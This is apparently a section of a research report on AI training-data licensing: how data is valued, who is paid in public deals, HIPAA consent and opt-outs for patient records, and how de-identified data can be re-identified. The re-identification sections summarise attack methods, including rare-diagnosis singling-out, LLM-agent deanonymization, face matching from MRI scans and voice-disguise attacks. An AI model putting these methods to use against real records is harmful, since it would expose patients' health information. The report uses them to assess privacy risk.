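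In *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications*, Soenksen, Ma and colleagues (2022) calculated Shapley values using records from 6,485 hospital patients. They trained models to diagnose ten chest conditions and to predict length of stay and death within 48 hours. Models that combined sources performed 6% to 33% better, on average, than models that used one. Images contributed most to the diagnoses, while measurements over time contributed most to the other two tasks, so a fair split depends on what the buyer is building. Adding more sources brought diminishing returns, probably because the sources repeated some information. If the scans and notes in the example overlapped so much that together they added only 4 points, their fair shares would fall to 1.5 and 2.5 points.

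These calculations take a lot of computing because they require training a model on every combination of sources. With 11 sources there are 2,047 combinations, and Soenksen and colleagues trained 14,324 small models in all. With 20 sources, a single task would require more than a million models, far too many if each one is a large language model. *Local Shapley* (2026) still calls the exact calculation "computationally prohibitive".

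*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) describes an approximation that requires less computation because it measures contributions while the model trains. At each step, it compares the adjustment that a training example makes to the model with the adjustment that would reduce the model's error on a test example. The more closely the two agree, the more credit the training example receives. The most efficient version adds almost no time to training. Wang and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2, an old and small language model, and found that about 16% of a widely used text collection had made the model worse, so a fair payment for that portion would be negative by this measure.

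This could support royalties but not an upfront price, because the result arrives after the developer has bought the data and trained on it. The developer also controls the training run, so it can influence the measurement that determines what it pays. In tests of leading attribution methods, *FU-AUTHOR* (2026) found that a company could shift measured credit from authors' books to copyright-free text, and so pay the authors less. It could do this by training further on the authors' works, or by making the model "unlearn" some of the free material. Neither step breaks the proposed rules, and both can help the company get more value out of the books.

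It is therefore unsurprising that real contracts seldom mention Shapley values. A flat fee may be unfair, but both sides can calculate it.

### Who gets paid in public deals

Jia, Oala and colleagues compiled 73 publicly reported data deals from 2016 to 2025 in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026). They recorded the buyer, the seller, the type of data, the amount and any arrangement to share revenue. No amount was public for 57 of the deals. Disclosed revenue totaled $677.3 million. Only six deals mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the data, and only one of those included a figure, $2,500 a book for HarperCollins authors.

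The total is less exact than it looks. It combines contracts of different lengths. News Corp's contract, which accounts for 37% of the total, covers five years, while the $60 million for Reddit's posts covers one. Where reports gave a range, Jia and colleagues used the lowest figure. The list also leaves out some amounts that were public. For example, it has no figure for Amazon's deal with the New York Times, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report as $20 million to $25 million a year.

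The count of six deals that share revenue with creators may be too high or too low. Two of them, by the AI search company Perplexity and by ProRata, share revenue with news publishers, which may not pass it on to their journalists. Jia and colleagues also leave out Le Monde, whose journalists receive 25% of the revenue from its AI deals. The published record supports their statement that creators' documented royalties round to zero, but five of the six deals disclose no amount, so nobody outside those deals knows what creators earned.

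Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that 7 paid the original creators. They conclude that the other 17 rewarded only intermediaries, but their list doesn't fully support this. The list includes the takeover of a data-software company, the sale of a 49% stake in Scale AI and a free public data set, none of which is a licence that could have included royalties. They mark several other entries "unclear" or "partial". Jia and colleagues' list has a similar problem, since four of its 73 entries are lawsuits. Both studies still find that creators are paid in a minority of known deals, and correcting these entries probably wouldn't reverse that finding.

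It is much less clear whether the finding extends to medical, audio or movement data. Both studies depend on public announcements and lean towards text and news. Of Jia and colleagues' 73 deals, 26 involve news and 15 academic material. They label one deal as health and one as audio, but list two early agreements between British hospitals and the AI company DeepMind under "academic". The lists are also small and ageing. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) puts the number of content licensing deals at about 280 by April 2026. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 deals by publishers, says training is becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

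Oderinwale and Kazlauskas both work at Open Data Labs. Oala, joint lead author on the larger study, works at Brickroad, which hosts an online version of the study's list. Both firms have a stake in how data markets develop, and the researchers argue in both papers that the present market works badly. Readers can check the individual deals against press reports, so this conflict of interest affects the interpretation more than the counts.

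### What the intermediaries do for their money

Not every dollar paid to a publisher or broker is taken from a creator. If Freepik passed on everything it earned, at 3 cents a picture, a photographer with 500 pictures in the collection would receive $15. Finding that photographer, confirming who owns the pictures and sending the payment could easily cost more. Jurcys and Fenwick argue more generally that millions of creators cannot each negotiate with dozens of AI companies, and that a single work adds almost nothing to a model trained on a vast collection. They say publishers and similar companies make a deal possible by bundling the works, and also put up capital and take on risk.

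Health data requires even more preparation. Zhang and Zhu describe costs that a data holder bears whatever the size of the sale, such as negotiating the agreement, getting approval from its managers and documenting why the buyer may have the data. Other costs, such as extraction, cleaning, formatting and de-identification, rise with volume. Owners of image collections have similar expenses. One of the start-ups that Zhang and Zhu's project followed ran into difficulty because a platform felt the price offered did not cover what the platform had already spent building its collection.

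The Shapley example can also include the broker. Suppose the scans and notes together add only 5 points unless the broker links them. The 4-point bonus then needs all three parties, so each receives a third of it. The scans' holder gets 3.33 points, the notes' holder 4.33 and the broker 1.33, which is about 15% of the total. A broker with no data of its own can therefore have earned a share. Protege's usual cut is higher, at 25% to 30%, but it also finds the buyer and checks the rights, and the example's numbers are invented, so the comparison isn't evidence that Protege overcharges.

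These costs justify paying intermediaries something, but they don't explain why an intermediary should keep all the money left over. Jia and colleagues cite $203 million in data licences at Reddit, none of which went to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Reddit had to run the site and negotiate the contracts, but the split also depended on bargaining power. Its users had none, while Le Monde's journalists got their quarter because they had a union. Costs are the weakest justification for companies that resell scraped articles without paying for permission. Pachal puts that business at an estimated $1 billion and says that very little of the money reaches newsrooms.

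Jia and colleagues also argue that if people earn nothing from the data they produce, they will produce less, and developers will eventually suffer. They propose an exchange that would track contributions and pay for them. The argument is plausible for journalism, which costs money to make and which AI summaries may replace. It is much weaker for hospital scans or recorded phone calls, which hospitals and call centres would produce anyway. Payment may not help sellers of ordinary material much either. Jia and colleagues concede that where many people can supply similar data, developers may choose the cheapest and drive the price down.

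Patients' case for a share of the money therefore has to be about fairness, and it is not obvious who should receive it. A medical record describes the patient, but a doctor wrote it and a hospital paid to store it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list one large deal in patient data, in which the health data company Tempus was to receive $200 million over three years. They record no payment to the original source of the data.

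## How do patients' records come to be licensed, and do patients agree?

US hospitals and laboratories can usually license patients' records to AI developers without asking the patients, provided they de-identify the records first. Clinics seldom ask about licensing in the forms that patients sign.

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about a cough. The clinic records her symptoms, a hospital scans her chest and finds a tumour, and a laboratory tests a sample of it. All three may share her record, with her name on it, to treat her and to get paid. Any of them may later supply a de-identified copy to a broker or directly to a developer.

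HIPAA applies to only some of these parties. HHS, the federal health department, lists three kinds of "covered entity": health care providers, health plans such as insurers, and clearinghouses, which convert health information into standard formats. A provider counts only if it sends information electronically in certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. The law also covers business associates, the companies that handle identifiable records on a covered entity's behalf. It does not apply to anyone else, which leaves out most AI developers. It also leaves out companies that sell genetic tests directly to consumers, according to Proskauer's *Recent Class Actions Expose Data Privacy Risk in Acquisitions*.

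A business associate may use identifiable records only as its contract with the covered entity allows. A software company that stores the woman's notes for her clinic needs the clinic's permission, but not hers, to make a de-identified copy for its own business. She is unlikely ever to see the contract.

### When a patient has to sign

The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) forbids a hospital or its business associate from selling identifiable records without the patient's authorisation. It defines a sale as a disclosure for which the holder receives payment, directly or indirectly, from the recipient or on the recipient's behalf, so the rule applies even if the deal is called a licence.

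There are exceptions. A hospital may charge researchers a fee that covers only the cost of preparing and sending the records, if the research meets HIPAA's other conditions. A company may also transfer records to another company that buys it, an exception that matters in the litigation against the testing company Tempus.

A valid authorisation is much more specific than the usual clinic paperwork. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2020), the patient must sign and date a plain-language form that describes the information, each purpose, and who will disclose and receive it. The form must include an expiry date or event, although "none" is acceptable for research. If the hospital will be paid, the form must disclose this, but need not give the price. The hospital can't refuse to treat someone who won't sign, with a few exceptions,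 such as treatment in a research study.

A patient can revoke her authorisation in writing at any time, but this doesn't undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it, or change a model that a developer has already trained on her record.

A hospital that wanted to license 100,000 identifiable records would need 100,000 patient signatures. De-identifying the records removes that requirement. The hospital may do this itself or give the records to a business associate to de-identify, even if the hospital has no use for the de-identified copy. The method is either to remove a fixed list of identifiers or to have an expert confirm that the risk of re-identification is very small. HIPAA's privacy rules don't apply to the de-identified copy, so the hospital may charge whatever a buyer will pay.

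Hospitals have started to make money by licensing patients' records, according to Metnick's *Hospitals Are Fueling AI Innovation, Should They Own A Piece Of It?* (2026). Drug companies use the data to plan clinical trials and refine their marketing. Metnick is a lawyer whose firm represents some of the organisations she describes, and she writes mainly about how hospitals can share in the profits without damaging patients' trust.

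The law treats consent as a protection against being identified. Once a record is de-identified, patients have no legal say over who profits from it or how a model trained on it is used, although some patients object on those grounds.

### Tempus

Tempus sells genetic tests, many of them for people with cancer. A doctor orders a test to help choose a treatment, and Tempus analyses the sample and reports back. It also keeps the result and clinical information about the patient, and licenses de-identified data to drug companies. Because it trains models as well, Tempus is data holder, broker and developer at once. New data arrives with every order, so no outside broker has to persuade a hospital to open its archive.

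In April 2025 Tempus (2025) announced agreements with the drug company AstraZeneca and with Pathos, which develops cancer drugs using AI. The three are building a model from Tempus's de-identified cancer data, and each will receive the finished model. The $200 million Tempus was to receive covers model development as well as data licensing, so the data alone cost less than that. Tempus promised in the announcement to de-identify the data but did not mention patients' consent.

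Tempus signed data agreements with more than 70 customers during 2025, including Pfizer, Novartis, Merck and Eli Lilly, and put the remaining value of its contracts at more than $1.1 billion (Tempus, 2026). That figure is a maximum, because it assumes that customers take up every option and nobody ends a contract early.

Tempus took in $955.4 million from tests and $316.4 million from data and related applications in 2025. The data business is more profitable, with direct costs taking up 28% of its revenue, compared with 40% for testing. The company as a whole lost $245 million. Data revenue grew 31%, but much of the growth came from related parties, meaning companies or people with close ties to Tempus.

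| Data and applications revenue | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From related parties | $4.5 million | $65.3 million | 14-fold |
| From all other customers | $237.1 million | $251.2 million | +6% |
| Total | $241.6 million | $316.4 million | +31% |

Eric Lefkofsky, who founded and runs Tempus, also co-founded Pathos. That may explain much of the rise in related-party revenue, though Tempus did not name the related parties in its results. The 6% may understate demand from other customers, because a one-off item involving AstraZeneca appears to have raised the 2024 figure. Even so, the market for patients' data looks weaker than the headline growth suggests.

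The newer agreements that Tempus reported in February 2026 were with hospitals. NYU Langone Health joined Tempus in a multi-year study that will test patients' cancers repeatedly as they evolve, partly to develop AI diagnostic tools. Northwestern Medicine chose Tempus to expand genetic testing across its hospitals. People who join a study like NYU's normally sign a research consent form. But when a doctor simply orders a test, Tempus can license a de-identified copy of the result without the patient having agreed to research, at least under HIPAA.

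### The lawsuits over Ambry's genetic data

State law can be stricter. In February 2025 Tempus bought Ambry Genetics, a laboratory that tests for inherited disease. A year later, patients who had taken Ambry's tests began suing Tempus in federal court in Illinois. One of them, Jennifer Nash, sued with her young child. Their *Class Action Complaint* accuses Tempus of illegally obtaining Illinois residents' genetic information from Ambry. The court combined several suits in April 2026, according to The HIPAA Journal, and the plaintiffs filed their latest complaint in June.

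HIPAA offers these patients little help, because it doesn't treat the transfer of records in a company takeover as a sale. They rely mainly on the Illinois Genetic Information Privacy Act, under which a company generally needs a person's specific written authorisation to release their genetic test results. Damages range from $2,500 to $15,000 per violation, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. If a court found one violation for each of 10,000 patients, Tempus would owe at least $25 million. The plaintiffs also cite laws in California, Oregon, New Hampshire and New York.

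Tempus and Ambry say in their privacy notices that they disclose only de-identified genetic data. The plaintiffs reply that DNA can never be de-identified, because it reveals so much about a person and their relatives. They add that an earlier data breach showed Ambry had kept the links between genetic data and names. But the breach is weak evidence about what customers received, because a laboratory can keep names in its own files and send out copies without them.

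The plaintiffs also allege that Tempus licensed their data to more than 70 companies under agreements worth over $1.1 billion, according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Company's Acquisition of Genetic Testing Firm Sparks Landmark Privacy Lawsuit*. These figures match those Tempus published for its whole data business, so they don't show how many of the companies received Ambry's data or what that data was worth.

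### Pools of hospital records

Hospitals can also combine their records and control the pool themselves. A group of US health systems set up Truveta in 2020 to do this, and about 30 now contribute. Truveta holds de-identified records of more than 100 million patients and charges drug companies and researchers for access. The hospitals own part of the company, so they share in its value and have some control over how others use the data, but patients have neither. Truveta doesn't ask patients for consent to use their medical histories, but it does ask for consent in its genetic project, announced in January 2025 with the drug company Regeneron, to sequence leftover samples from volunteers.

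Epic, whose software stores many US hospitals' records, runs a pool of de-identified records called Cosmos, which covers about 300 million patients. Hospitals that contribute records can use the combined data for research. Epic and researchers from Microsoft and Yale used the records of 118 million of these patients to train models that predict future diagnoses and treatments. Hospitals do not have to sell an archive to an outside developer for this, but the result for patients is similar, because their records help train a company's model and their authorisation is not needed.

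The use of patients' records can cause disputes even when nobody sells them. Researchers in London trained a model called Foresight on de-identified National Health Service (NHS) data from about 57 million people, nearly the whole population of England. They worked inside a secure NHS computing environment, and the NHS did not license the records to a company. But the NHS had collected the data from family doctors for research on Covid-19, and in 2025 doctors' organisations complained that nobody had consulted them about training an AI model on it. NHS England paused the project that June.

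Patients in England can register a national opt-out from the use of their records for research and planning, but it did not apply to Foresight because the data was de-identified. To keep their family-doctor records out, patients had to register a separate opt-out with their family doctor. Although the work was public and non-commercial, the question of consent remained, because the objection was to using the records for a new purpose, which de-identification does not address.

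### What happens when patients try to opt out

In the year to October 2026, the reporter Alex Rosenblat registered as a patient at 25 clinics and hospitals in seven states to see whether she could keep her data from being shared. She describes the attempt in *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out* (2026), published by The Markup, which is part of the non-profit newsroom CalMatters.

University Hospitals, a non-profit system in Ohio, listed three uses of her data in its registration terms. It would share her record through Care Everywhere, a network run by Epic, and through CliniSync, a state-wide exchange. It would also own any photos, audio or video it took of her and could use them for any lawful purpose. The terms allowed her to refuse each use, but she needed 26 steps, a notary and a flight to Las Vegas to find out how. Even then, the hospital would not follow its own policy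 on refusing photos and recordings.

In The Markup's *The form asked my permission to share my health data* (2026), Rosenblat reported that the privacy notice at a Virginia clinic listed "Say No Thanks" among her choices. But the online form had only an "I accept" button, and she could not continue without clicking it. She emailed the company that handled the process, and within a day an employee promised to opt her out.

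This was apparently legal. HIPAA only requires a clinic to ask patients to acknowledge receiving its privacy notice, but an HHS spokeswoman told The Markup that the law doesn't prohibit a clinic from making them agree to the terms. For record exchanges, Florida and New York require explicit consent, Arizona and Maryland let patients opt out, and Virginia has no explicit rule of either kind.

Patients at the Virginia clinic who wanted to refuse had to leave the check-in form to do so. The Markup asked the three companies behind the clinic's check-in systems who had designed the form, and none gave a clear answer. Lucia Savage, a former federal health privacy official, suspected carelessness and called the form "a bunch of paper pasted onto a web page". The legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz called it a dark pattern, a design that steers people towards a choice they would not otherwise make.

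Neither article documents a sale of records to an AI developer. The exchanges exist mainly to let doctors see a patient's history, and the records in them still carry names. The October article says some consent forms cover using patients' data to train AI, but Rosenblat's cases concern data sharing more broadly. Her findings are relevant to licensing because they show how hard it can be to exercise a choice that a hospital says it offers.

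Even a successful opt-out from an exchange may not affect licensing. At UCLA Health (2024), patients who opt out of the exchange cannot stop their information from being shared for permitted research. UConn Health's *Tools for Sharing Your Medical Records* (2023) warns that the hospital may still lawfully disclose records by other means after a patient opts out of Care Everywhere. A patient who opts out could reasonably but wrongly believe that she has stopped all sharing.

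Opting out can be easier. Duke Health's *Opt Out of Care Everywhere* explains how to do it online in six steps. Duke uses the same Epic network as the Ohio hospital, so the software can support a simple refusal. Six is far fewer than Rosenblat's 26 steps, though the comparison is a little unfair because those steps also covered uses other than Care Everywhere.

### What patients know and want

Many patients don't know what they have signed. Rosenblat interviewed more than 20 patients, providers and other experts, and repeatedly heard that clinics ask people to sign forms they haven't seen. Paula Stannard, one of the government's most senior health privacy officials, was asked by her eye doctor's office to confirm that she had received a notice nobody had given her. Patients also overestimate how much the law protects them. In a 2023 Harris Poll for ClearDATA, which sells health-data security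 services, 81% of Americans assumed that HIPAA protects the data that health apps collect, but often it doesn't.

Patients' willingness to share their data depends on who would receive it. *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research* (Kim et al., 2019) surveyed 1,246 patients at two academic hospitals in California. Only 4% declined to share with researchers at their own hospital, but 28% declined to share with other non-profit institutions and 47% with for-profit ones, the category that covers commercial licensing. Patients outside academic hospitals may feel differently, but the differences between recipients are large.

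More recent evidence is weaker. *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey which found that patients are less willing to use AI for health care if it needs access to their personal data. The survey covered only 254 US adults, and its questions were about using AI tools rather than licensing records to the companies that make them.

### Opt-in, opt-out or no individual choice

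The argument for using records without asking patients' permission is that missing patients distort the data. Tu and colleagues (2004) reported an example in *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network*. Nurses asked stroke patients for permission to include their records and at first enrolled only 39% of them. Of the patients enrolled, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the others. Many of the missing patients had not refused; some died or went home before a nurse could ask. A model trained only on the enrolled patients would greatly underestimate how deadly strokes are.

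The size of such an error depends on how many people are missing and how much they differ from the rest:

error = share missing × (rate among those included − rate among those missing)

If 60% of patients are missing and their death rate is 14.8 percentage points higher than that of the patients included, as in the stroke registry, the data will understate the overall death rate by about 8.9 points. If only 5% are missing, the same difference produces an error of 0.7 points. So the choice between opt-in and opt-out depends heavily on how many people each leaves out.

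De Man and colleagues (2023) reviewed the evidence in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health Data in Scientific Research*. On average, 84% of patients agreed in studies that used opt-in, so opt-in need not ruin a data set. But the people who agreed tended to be better educated and have higher incomes, and consent rates varied a lot between studies. In the one study that tried both methods, 21% of patients opted in, whereas about 96% stayed in when they were included by default. Most of the studies in the review concerned academic research. Given the answers that Kim and colleagues received about for-profit institutions, fewer patients would probably agree to commercial licensing.

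However, a high rate of agreement isn't always good evidence of consent. Every patient who completed the Virginia clinic's online form clicked "I accept", including Rosenblat, who was trying to refuse. An opt-in like that would produce an almost complete data set but wouldn't show what patients wanted. In a real opt-in, patients can say no and still see the doctor, as HIPAA already requires for the sale of identifiable records.

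Opt-out preserves more of the data than opt-in. In 2021 more than a million people in England opted out in a single month, after the government announced a plan to collect family doctors' records centrally, but total opt-outs still came to only about 5% of the population. The European Health Data Space, the EU's planned system for reusing health records, will also rely on an opt-out. Even when the overall rate is low, some groups can opt out at much higher rates. The Markup notes that patients who seek an abortion may not want their records to reach a state that criminalises it. If many of them opted out, a model trained on the remaining records would learn little about their care.

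The argument that opt-outs bias the data is also weaker for commercial data than for a national registry, because commercial data is already incomplete. Tempus has data only on people whose doctors ordered a test, and Truveta only on patients of its member hospitals. A company that accepts those gaps has little basis for claiming that losing another 5% of patients would make its data useless. It could also measure the loss, since hospitals can compare the age, sex and diagnoses of patients who opt out with those of patients who stay.

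Another argument against individual choice is that using a de-identified record harms no one, because nobody can tell whose it is. This addresses fears about exposure, to the extent that de-identification works. It doesn't address the objection of a patient who is happy for her own hospital to study her record but doesn't want a drug company to profit from it, and the California survey suggests that such patients are common. Respecting her wishes isn't technically difficult, since the hospital can mark her file and exclude it before removing names from the rest.

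For commercial licensing of de-identified records, the evidence favours an opt-out that is easy to use and explicitly covers licensing. Developers would probably lose a small part of their data, and hospitals could offer the opt-out in the patient portals they already run. Stacey Tovino, a law professor whom The Markup paid as a consultant, proposes that any notice of a right to opt out should link directly to a way to do it. Rosenblat put a similar idea to Stannard, who replied that HHS could consider it. The case for opt-in is stronger for genetic data, which also reveals information about relatives who never visited the laboratory.

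## Does de-identification protect the people recorded?

De-identification makes it hard to find a particular person in a large data set, but it seldom makes that person anonymous. A rare diagnosis, a face in a head scan, a voice or a way of moving can single out a person whose record has no name on it. The risk depends mostly on what an attacker already knows and how many other people the attacker has to rule out.

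### HIPAA's two methods and the European test

HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify a record. Under Safe Harbor, the holder removes 18 kinds of identifiers of the patient or the patient's relatives, employers or household members. These include names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers, voice prints and full-face photographs "and any comparable images". The holder must remove everything but the year from dates and group all ages over 89 into a single category. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The holder must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains.

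Under Expert Determination, the holder can keep more detail, such as exact dates, if a specialist in statistical methods finds that the risk of identifying a patient is "very small" and documents the analysis. The rule gives no number for "very small". The specialist has to consider whether an "anticipated recipient" could identify a patient from the data alone or by combining it with other reasonably available information. That judgement may not hold if a broker later passes the data to a company the specialist never considered.

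HHS acknowledges that both of HIPAA's de-identification methods leave some risk that someone could trace a record back to the patient. HIPAA's privacy rules still stop applying once the record is de-identified, although some US export limits continue to cover it.

European law sets a stricter test than HIPAA, so a file that is outside HIPAA in the United States could still be personal data in France. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* that EU and UK law treat data as anonymous only if identification is unlikely by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A record without a name generally remains personal data, and subject to the law, if it contains a dated sequence of treatments that only one patient has had. Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it, because a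 hospital that keeps the key to its patient codes can identify people whom a researcher cannot.

### How ordinary details single someone out

Suppose a Safe Harbor data set covers an area with 20,000 people, roughly the smallest the rule allows, and gives each patient's sex and birth year. With two sexes and about 80 birth years, there are 160 groups:

20,000 / (2 × 80) = 125 people per group

One record also mentions a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people. The chance that none of the other 124 people in the patient's group has the disease is 0.9999 to the power of 124, or about 98.8%. Anyone who knows that a local man born in 1961 has this disease can almost certainly pick out his record and read the rest of it.

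The example assumes residents are spread evenly across ages and sexes, and that the disease is equally common in every group. Very old people are fewer, so they are easier to single out, but a disease that mostly affects old men would be less rare among them. Many three-digit ZIP areas also have far more residents. With 400,000, each group would have 2,500 people and the chance would fall to about 78%. The attacker also has to know about the diagnosis, perhaps as a colleague or from a news report. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study in which researchers used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records in Washington State hospital data that contained no names or addresses.

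A common measure of this risk is k-anonymity. A data set is k-anonymous if every record shares its potentially identifying details with at least k − 1 others. If every resident were in the example's data set, k would be 125 for area, sex and birth year. Adding the diagnosis would reduce it to 1. Grouping birth years by decade wouldn't help much, since the patient would still have about an 88% chance of being the only one in his group with the disease. The holder would have to replace the diagnosis with a much broader category. If that category covered a tenth of the population, about 12 people would share the same area, sex, birth year and category.

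Some public bodies set a threshold at about that size. The US Medicare agency suppresses counts of fewer than 11 patients, according to *PrivMeSA* (2026). Ontario's privacy commissioner has used a risk threshold of 0.09, or about one in 11, according to *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026). But a group that is large enough can still reveal a diagnosis. If all 12 records in a group mention HIV, an attacker who knows that a neighbour is in the group learns his diagnosis without working out which record is his.

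Broad categories also remove much of the detail that developers pay for. When a patient's records are linked through tokens, each new record adds details that may be unique to that patient. The linked multimodal datasets that developers value most are therefore among the hardest to protect.

### Doctors' notes

A de-identified note can still reveal who the patient is, either because the software missed an identifier or because the remaining text describes the patient too well. Palacios and colleagues measured how often software missed identifiers in 100 notes from children's cancer care at a Texas hospital, which contained 5,322 identifiers. The language model with the best overall score, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed 96.0% of them. Stanford's purpose-built tool removed 75.9%, though it ran without the list of each patient's known details that it normally uses. At 96%, about two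 identifiers remain in the average note. Most of the identifiers were dates, however, and a single date rarely identifies anyone by itself.

The human annotators also missed some identifiers. The language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who checked 49 of them found that all were genuine identifiers. They were local terms, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, which a general tool would not be expected to recognise.

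A tool that works well at one hospital can also fail at another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a different collection of notes, while simpler dictionary tools found 97%. A broker that takes notes from 500 facilities therefore can't rely on a single accuracy figure.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested what notes reveal after de-identification. They took 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, removed the identifiers with a standard tool and trained a small language model to guess six facts from the remaining text. These were the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, plus the year and month of the note. The model guessed sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. The simulated attacker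 then searched a list of patients for everyone who fitted the guesses and picked one at random:

chance of success = chance that all the guesses are right × (1 / number of patients who fit)

For example, if the guesses were right half the time and narrowed the candidates to 150 patients, the attacker would succeed about once in 300 attempts. The highest success rate in the experiment was similar, at 0.34%. This was about 37 times the rate the attacker could get by always guessing the most common answers.

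The 0.34% rate is low, and it was calculated for an attacker who has a complete list of the hospital's patients. But the attack used a language model from 2018 and searched with only the six guesses, not the medical history. The rate is also an average, so patients with unusual histories may face a much higher risk.

Newer attacks use AI agents that can search the web. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) gave such agents 822 invented interviews, each based on public information about a real person. The best agents named the person in 47% to 48% of cases. Masking the names of people, places and organisations helped little. In a sample of interviews where agents could identify the person, at least one agent could still do so in 85.3% after masking.

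These interviews were about work, not health, and the people interviewed had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, which made them much easier to find online than most patients. When Wen and Li tried 1,250 real anonymised interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The agents matter mainly because they reduce the work an attack takes. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that identifies pseudonymous internet users from their posts, a task that would take a dedicated investigator hours. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) revisits a classic test that uses film ratings released by Netflix. From very few ratings, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

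### Faces in head scans

An MRI scan of the head records the skin as well as the brain, so software can rebuild the patient's face from it. Schwarz, Prakaashana and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing de-facing software MiDeFace and mri_reface*, photographed 207 volunteers who had been scanned. Microsoft's face recognition software matched 203 of them (98.1%) to the correct scan. In 2019, an earlier version matched 83% of 84 people.

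"De-facing" software removes the face from a scan or replaces it with an average one. One program reduced the match rate to 8.2% and another to 11.6%, with only small effects on brain measurements. Microsoft has since restricted access to its face recognition, but free software is good enough for many attacks. In *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants* (2025), Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues used free software to match 58% to 59% of 182 people to their unaltered scans.

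These tests start with a photograph and search a small set of scans, which is much easier than starting with a scan and searching a whole city. In *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024) simulated how the match rate for de-faced scans would fall as the number of possible matches grew. They also simulated a more skilled attacker who improves face recognition by filling the gap in the scan with an average face.

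| Possible matches | De-faced scan | De-faced scan, average face added |
|---|---|---|
| 157 | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| 6,500 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 70,000 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 865,000 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

The largest group is roughly the size of the Pittsburgh area's population aged 20 to 49. An attacker who also knows that the patient is a Black woman in her late twenties has only about 6,500 candidates, so demographic details in the record can remove much of the protection. Jwa and colleagues did not simulate unaltered scans, so the table doesn't show how quickly the 98.1% would fall.

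It is unclear whether a head scan counts as a "comparable image", which Safe Harbor requires the holder to remove. The question came up at a 2023 National Cancer Institute workshop. Removing the face from a scan costs so little that a holder has no good reason to leave it in, whatever the answer. But removing faces does not solve the whole problem, because software can tell whether two chest X-rays taken years apart belong to the same patient, according to *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026).

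### Voices

Software usually disguises a speaker by separating the words from the sound of the voice and re-creating them in an artificial voice. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which the systems also had to preserve the speaker's emotions, which call centres want to analyse.

The competition measures privacy by the equal error rate. An attacker's software scores how similar two recordings are and declares a match above a chosen cut-off. The equal error rate is the error at the cut-off where the software accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right speaker. A rate of 50% means the attacker is guessing, and 0% means the disguise has failed completely. In a follow-up contest, *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025), the best attackers cut the rate by 25% to 44% compared with the standard attack. The rate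 stayed above 25% for the best disguises, a level the organisers call "moderate protection".

People whose voices have been disguised are much easier to identify from several clips than from one. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) disguised the voices of 4,949 people and tried to match each voice against up to 22,024 known speakers. With one clip, most speakers were hardly ever identified. With five clips, the attackers identified most speakers in every one of 55 attempts. The clips averaged about five seconds, so five contain less speech than most phone calls. A broker can't solve this by removing the most recognisable voices, because the speakers at greatest risk changed with the disguise and the attacker, and only five people were consistently among the easiest to identify.

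Dufour and colleagues assumed that the attacker had labelled recordings of everyone in the data and could train on speech disguised with the same software. *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets* (Wiepert, Malin and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the first assumption matters, using undisguised voices. When the attacker had recordings of only five of the people in the data, the voice-matching software produced 1.41 false matches for every correct one after six million comparisons. When the attacker had recordings of everyone, fewer than 1 in 100 matches were false.

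Other information in the file can help identify a speaker. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues, 2026) combined disguised speech with detailed information about where people lived, using a partly simulated data set. The probability of singling out a speaker rose from 0.380 to 0.718. The voice alone had added only 0.012 to the baseline, so a broker that disguises voices but leaves precise locations in the file loses much of the benefit.

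### Body movement

People can sometimes recognise their friends from movement alone. In a 1977 study with six participants, people who saw only eight moving points attached to a friend's body identified the friend 38% of the time, according to *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023).

The strongest modern test, *Truth in Motion* (2023), used recordings of more than 55,000 players of Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game in which players swing at blocks in time to music. Software trained on each player's other sessions identified the right person 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of head and hand movement, and 73.20% of the time from ten seconds. More recent work covers the whole body but far fewer people. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on disguising motion data, cites an accuracy of about 80% among 40 people when only their joints were visible.

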